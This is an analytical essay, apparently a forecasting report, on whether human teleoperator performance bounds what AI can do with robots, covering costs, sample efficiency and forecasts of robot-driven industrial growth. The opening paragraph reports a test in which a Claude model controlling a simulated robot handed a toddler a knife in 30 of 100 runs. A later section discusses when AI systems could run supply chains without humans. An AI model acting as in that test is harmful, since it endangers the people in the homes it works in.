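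Reliability may be the harder limit in homes. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared how Claude models behaved in written scenarios and when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. The models nearly always behaved safely in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so failures would be rarer in ordinary use. But a model that controls thousands of robots would repeat the same mistake in many homes.

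## Whether human skill sets a lower bound for AI

The best general-purpose models can walk a simulated humanoid to its goal but hardly ever get a dish into the dishwasher. These results are weak evidence of what a much more capable AI could do with the same machine. Forecasters can instead reason from what human operators achieve, but how well this works depends on what they want to conclude.

### What an operator's success proves

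When an operator completes a task through a robot, it shows that the robot's body can do the task, but not how reliably. If an operator succeeds in one attempt in ten, a company that films 20 attempts has an 88% chance of recording at least one success to publish.

Repeated trials are more informative. After n successes in a row, a forecaster can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 0.05^(1/n). This lower bound is 74% after 10 successes, 95% after 59 and 99% after 299. Long jobs need very high success rates at each step, because a job with 50 steps succeeds 90% of the time only if each step succeeds 99.8% of the time.

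A demonstration doesn't establish the cost either. In the conversation with Cotra, Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. An operator could still give an impressive demonstration with it.

A robot body may also be more capable than operators' results suggest, since people can work much faster when they guide a robot's arms directly than when they control them through replica arms. An operator's speed is therefore only a lower bound on the speed the body allows.

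Human operators set no lower bound for AI on tasks that nobody has managed through a robot. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* reports that an average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kilograms and the five-fingered Shadow hand only 4. Researchers are working on artificial muscles and electronic skin, and AI could speed up their design, but engineers would still have to build prototypes and test whether they survive a month of hard use.

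One reply is that people can redesign the task instead of improving the robot's hand. Lee is sceptical about humanoids but accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if machines had bigger knobs. The offshore industry has done something similar with its valves and plugs, but refitting a whole economy would take time and money.

### What the skill claim assumes

The skill claim rests on three premises. The AI can learn any skill that people can learn, including skills that take physical practice. It receives the same sensor data as the operator and can give the robot the same commands. It also responds at least as fast. If all three are true, the AI can learn whatever an operator can learn, because an operator only sends commands in response to sensor data.

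Some of the disagreement about the first premise is over definitions. A commenter on the Inference Magazine article argues that rapid improvement of AI by AI would not be a true "intelligence explosion" unless the resulting systems were substantially better than people at using an arbitrary teleoperated robot. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher, also counts robot control among the brain's tasks. He thinks many economists reject forecasts of explosive growth because they picture something close to current AI, which is weak at robotics.

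This definition of advanced AI guarantees that the skill claim is true, but it also makes the claim useless for predicting dates, because nobody could say that such an AI had arrived until it had learned to control robots.

Binder starts instead from an AI that can do every remote job. Operating a robot from a console is a remote job, so if the definition includes it, the skill claim is again true by definition. Otherwise, the claim is a prediction that abilities developed in jobs such as engineering and animation will carry over to controlling a gripper, which is plausible but could be wrong.

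### Objections to the skill claim

One objection is that human operators already have evolved motor systems and a lifetime of bodily experience. In the late 1980s, the computer scientist Hans Moravec and others noted that computers did well on intelligence tests but failed at tasks young children could do. Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics start-up Skild AI, makes a similar point in Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025). A robot skipping down a pavement interacts only with the ground, whereas a person picking up a bottle continuously uses vision to correct the movement. An AI could therefore match people at desk work while lacking abilities that people don't notice they have.

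*The data black hole at the center of AI* replies that the human genome is too small to store the equivalent of a trained model. The genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while leading AI models take up terabytes. Evolution probably gave people good ways of learning, and they acquire the skills during their lives. This reply is only partly convincing, because those ways of learning could be what an AI lacks.

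Teleoperation also removes some of the advantages that evolution gave people. The reflex that tightens a person's fingers around a slipping glass doesn't help an operator who can't feel the glass. Operators still benefit from evolved abilities to guide movements by sight and predict how objects will move. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that AI can match people using their bare hands than against the claim that it can match operators.

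An AI could make up for missing experience by practising on many robots at once. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, and a thousand robots working around the clock would accumulate that many hours in five days. Developers could then copy the resulting skill to every robot of the same model.

But the hours are not equivalent, and robots can't collect them faster than real time. Dr Tidd, a researcher at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, explains in its *Teaching robots* that each attempt also changes the starting conditions for the next. People often have to reset the objects. Simulation avoids both limits, but simulators are least accurate for cloth, liquids and contact, and much of the work that is hard for robots involves these.

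A second objection is that engineers design the controls for human hands. The da Vinci console is easy to learn because it reuses hand skills that adults already have, so the fact that surgeons learn it quickly is weak evidence that an AI would quickly learn to control the same robot.

An AI doesn't need those controls, because it can command the joints directly and read their sensors as numbers. This should help most with complex hands, since an operator holding a controller with one trigger can't move 25 joints separately. But the usual controls come with software that works out joint angles and keeps the robot balanced, and an AI with direct access has to do that work itself. General-purpose models did far worse when they had to set motor forces themselves. A fair forecast would let the AI choose between direct access and the operator's controls.

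AI ability is also uneven. A system with "human-level general ability" could be far better than people at mathematics and far worse at handling plates. Even within one set of robot tests, the best model played a tune on a toy piano every time, but no model could reliably load a dishwasher. The skill claim requires human-level ability in whatever the robot task demands, which a high average does not guarantee.

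Developers will probably find the AI's weak spots and train it to overcome them, as the usual reply says. But that reply relies on robot data, money and time, so it is a different argument from the one based on human operators, which was appealing because it suggested general ability would be enough.

Large models can also be too slow to control a robot's movements directly. Developers can instead have the large model plan while a faster policy moves the robot. But the two do not always work well together, even when each is capable, since language models have sometimes rejected a policy's good proposals. Forecasters should therefore evaluate the combined system.

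### Should pretraining count as the AI's lifetime?

*The data black hole at the center of AI* contrasts people, who can learn to operate almost any humanoid or robot arm within hours, with AI systems that still can't do complex, open-ended tasks after millions of hours of demonstrations. But the comparison can change enormously if it includes an adult beginner's lifetime of experience and an AI model's pretraining.

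The clearest figures are for driving. The essay puts a teenager's driving practice at about 20 hours. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. The table converts those distances to hours, assuming an average of 30 miles per hour, and compares them with both the teenager's practice and 16 years of waking life (about 93,000 hours).

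| | Hours driven | Multiple of 20 hours' practice | Multiple of 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 | 70 |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million | 3,600 |

These ratios are rough because a company may not train on every mile, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Even so, including the teenager's earlier life shrinks the gap by a factor of more than 4,500.

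*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues for including people's prior knowledge. In a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people took under two minutes to finish a simple computer game. When the researchers disguised the objects so players could no longer recognise ladders or enemies, players took over 20 minutes. Much of what looks like fast learning is therefore knowledge people already have. The essay also points out that Tesla's onboard computer has room for a model of roughly 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while the brain has about 150 trillion connections. Smaller models generally need more data to reach the same performance.

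Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects in the essay's comments that AI would still lag behind people even with the same experience. He says no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn in 30 hours to drive as well as a person. The essay's author guesses in reply that a much larger version of an existing algorithm would have about a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. That is still hundreds of times more driving than a teenager needs.

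*The data black hole at the center of AI* gives another reason to doubt that pretraining explains everything. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, but a pretrained model still needs vast amounts of data for each new skill. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than a typical person on unfamiliar games, which suggests that this is changing, though the games were much simpler than robots.

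Whether to count earlier experience depends on the question. A comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn should include both the person's lifetime of experience and the AI's pretraining. A forecast of how soon a new robot will be useful can leave out both, because the operator will already have grown up and the AI will already be pretrained when the robot arrives. The pretraining can be left out only if it did not include the same robot or task. The forecast must also count all data collected for the new robot, including operators' demonstrations and practice by other robots of the same model.

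People have usually learned faster by this measure. Students approached an expert's speed within five attempts at a task, while recent policies trained on 50 or 60 demonstrations. Companies have since announced models that need only one demonstration, which could reverse the comparison if the models work as well on a wide range of tasks.

An AI could learn more slowly than a person and still need less practice per robot than a person needs, because what it learns can be copied. The robots that learned to pack phones practised for about 660 robot-hours in their last stage of training. If a company copied the result to a thousand robots, that stage would average about 40 minutes of practice per robot.

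### Why remote robot labour is rare

If people can learn to operate robots within hours, it is puzzling that so few do it for a living. Some forecasters blame the robots' bodies. They argue that many people around the world have general intelligence and would operate robots for very low pay, so if employers don't hire them, the robots must be too slow, fragile or expensive to be useful.

Others blame weak control. In the online discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, one contributor points out that human-operated robots can fold sheets, move boxes and get around cluttered rooms, and cost little compared with human salaries. The contributor expects that if a cheap AI could control a robot as well as an ordinary operator, there would be billions of robots within a few years.

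Those who blame weak control have to explain why robots with human operators, who already provide good control, are not more common. One explanation is that the operator costs too much for the amount of work that gets done. The cost of as much work as a person does in an hour by hand is:

C = (w + r) / s

The operator's hourly wage is w, the robot's hourly cost is r, and the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's is s. Suppose w is $5, r is $3 and s is 1/4. Four hours of robot work then replace one hour of human work, at a cost of 4 × ($5 + $3) = $32 with an operator or 4 × $3 = $12 without one. An employer who pays local workers $20 an hour would want the robot only if it didn't need an operator.

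| Speed compared with a person | Cost with operator | Cost without operator |
|---|---|---|
| One half | $16 | $6 |
| One quarter | $32 | $12 |
| One eighth | $64 | $24 |

With these costs and a $20 local wage, a robot that works at 15% to 40% of human speed is worth using only if it doesn't need an operator. The rarity of remote labour is therefore weak evidence that the robot bodies are useless.

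The bottom row is evidence against the view that control is the main obstacle. Experienced operators typically took seven to ten times as long on household tasks as people using their bare hands. At one eighth of human speed, the robot still costs $24 without the operator, so an AI that only matched operators would not make it worth using. The AI would have to be faster, or the robot would have to be cheaper.

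The AI also costs money to run. At $5 an hour, the total at quarter speed is $32 again. In one recent test, GPT-6 Astra cost about $5 per attempt to move an object.

Durability also affects the cost of robot labor. A $20,000 robot that lasts 10,000 working hours costs $2 an hour to own, or $8 per human-equivalent hour if it works at a quarter of human speed. If it lasts only 2,000 hours, it costs $10 an hour, or $40 per human-equivalent hour. This supports the view that robots are limited by their bodies, although the robot could still be strong and dexterous enough for the job.

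Companies do use remote labour where one operator can look after several robots. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* describes about 60 workers in Manila who monitor robots that restock shelves in more than 300 Tokyo shops. If a robot drops a can, a worker may put on a headset and pick it up by remote control. Slashdot's article of the same title reports that the workers intervene about 4% of the time and earn $250 to $315 a month. In the example above, paying a $5-an-hour operator for only 4% of the time would add 20 cents an hour to the robot's cost, for a total of $12.80 at quarter speed, before the cost of monitoring.

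The shop robots also have a narrow job. The South China Morning Post describes them as largely autonomous arms that restock drinks in refrigerators, with remote control as a fallback.

Other operators work mainly to produce training data. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day using a robot to pour the same cup of coffee. His employer can profit from the data even if the coffee costs far too much to sell. International Business Times' *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (November 2026) reported that a San Francisco start-up, Aktoria Robotics, was offering companies remote operators for tasks their robots could not yet do alone.

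The shops and the start-up suggest that people are most useful as a backup for robots that mostly control themselves. If weak control is the main obstacle, this kind of work should spread to new jobs as policies improve and each operator can supervise more robots. If the robots' bodies are the main obstacle, better policies will make existing jobs cheaper but add few new ones.

### What forecasts of industrial growth assume

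Some forecasts of rapid industrial growth assume much more than the skill claim. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates how fast robots could multiply once AI can "manipulate robots as well as humans can manipulate their bodies". Even experienced operators fall far short of that standard with current robots. Meeting it would require better robot bodies or controls, as well as AI with human-level ability.

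Forethought illustrates how much this matters with a hypothetical $100,000 humanoid that can do any physical job as well as a person. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot would produce three times as much by working day and night, and its AI would double that output by directing it as well as the best workers. It would therefore earn $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months.

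At a quarter of that speed, the robot would earn $60,000 and take 20 months to pay for itself. At an eighth, it would take 40 months. Forethought lengthens the original figure because new factories are expensive and slow to build, then shortens it because AI would replace costly human planning. Its final estimate is that the number of robots would double in about a year or less.

Forethought puts more weight on another method that avoids the assumption about humanoids. American manufacturing produces goods worth about half the value of its factories and equipment each year, so it could in theory reproduce them in two years. Forethought expects that running factories around the clock under AI control would shorten this to about a year, though it calls the analysis a rough research note. The method still assumes that AI can do the manual work in those factories. Binder's similar figure for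 a fully automated economy also depends on AI doing physical work.

Physical output could grow before robots are ready if AI tells people what to do. Forethought estimates a one-time gain of about tenfold from more productive workers, better-run firms and office workers moving into manual jobs. Kaufman (2026), in *Teleoperated Humans*, expects AI guidance of human workers to change the physical world sooner than robots do, and compares it to a driver following satellite navigation. Shulman also expects people to do physical work for AI systems until there are enough robots. This growth would not depend on the skill claim, but it would be limited by the number of people and how well they can work.

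According to Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, thinks superintelligent AI could create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories. An AI far more capable than people might design better robots as well as control them. Operators' records cannot test that forecast, because they show only what people can do with existing robots.

### Cotra's and Lee's forecasts

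Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that if every human died, AI systems could still expand their population and run the mines, power plants and chip factories they depend on. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years, and *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as plausible within five to ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, has a median estimate of 50 years, and sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

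Cotra thinks limited intelligence holds robots back more than their bodies do. She expects companies to train AI on valuable physical tasks, and the systems to get better at learning unfamiliar ones by reading, experimenting and making mistakes. A very capable AI might also invent small, partly biological machines, so her forecast does not depend entirely on humanoids.

Lee is doubtful mainly because physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Six years before the conversation, he wrote about sidewalk delivery robots that seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to hundreds of millions of affordable, easily repaired robots. He also expects people to keep doing the last 1% of many jobs, such as handling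 an unusual problem at a mine in Chile. Those people would have to be near the work, so a few thousand of them could not cover the world.

The evidence from operators favours Cotra's view of what current bodies can do. Simple grippers have worked close to human speed when a person guided them directly, so better control could get much more out of existing robots. But this evidence does little to answer Lee's concerns about repairs and durability, because most operator studies last only minutes or hours, and a robot that finishes every trial can still wear out within a week.

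Cotra would make her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated, and she wants to track the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids produced. Lee would make his earlier if production of humanoids took off, even if their hands were poor. He would also watch how much humanoids cost and how easily they can be repaired. Neither forecast is a direct estimate of when AI will match a human operator, which could happen many years before AI could run its own supply chain.

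### How to use operator data in a forecast

A forecaster should start with a particular task and a standard, such as "load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen, with 95% success, for less than $20 per human-equivalent hour". A claim like "AI can control robots" is too vague to test. The forecaster should then find the best operator record for the chosen task or a very similar one. The record should include the robot, the controls, any delay, the operator's experience, the speed compared with bare hands, the success rate, the date, and whether software helped or anyone had adapted the objects.

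Different records support different conclusions.

| What happened | What a forecaster can infer |
|---|---|
| Operators succeeded repeatedly | The body permits the task at that speed and success rate |
| Operators failed with a poor view, a delay or clumsy controls | Little about the body |
| People failed even when guiding the arms directly | The body is probably the obstacle |
| Beginners improved quickly | The controls suit people, but an AI might learn faster or slower |

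The forecaster should then estimate the body, the AI and the cost separately. Suppose the question is whether robots will meet the dishwasher standard by the end of 2028. The forecaster might give a 90% chance that an affordable body will permit it, because operators have loaded dishwashers through similar robots. Given such a body, they might give a 60% chance that an AI will control it well enough by then, and given both, a 50% chance that the cost will be low enough. The overall chance in this illustration is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27%. A forecaster who treated a successful demonstration as nearly the whole answer would have said 90%.

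The date of a test matters because robots and AI are both improving. An operator's old result is still a valid lower bound on what the tested robot can do, but a newer robot may be able to do much more. Poor AI results go out of date even faster, so forecasters should compare operators with the latest models and check whether anyone has repeated the older tests.

One policy has already beaten human operators at plugging in an Ethernet cable with the same robot. When a policy has outperformed operators on the same robot and task, its speed and success rate are a better starting point than theirs for estimating what AI can do. The operators' record is then most useful for the parts of the job that the policy has not yet tried.
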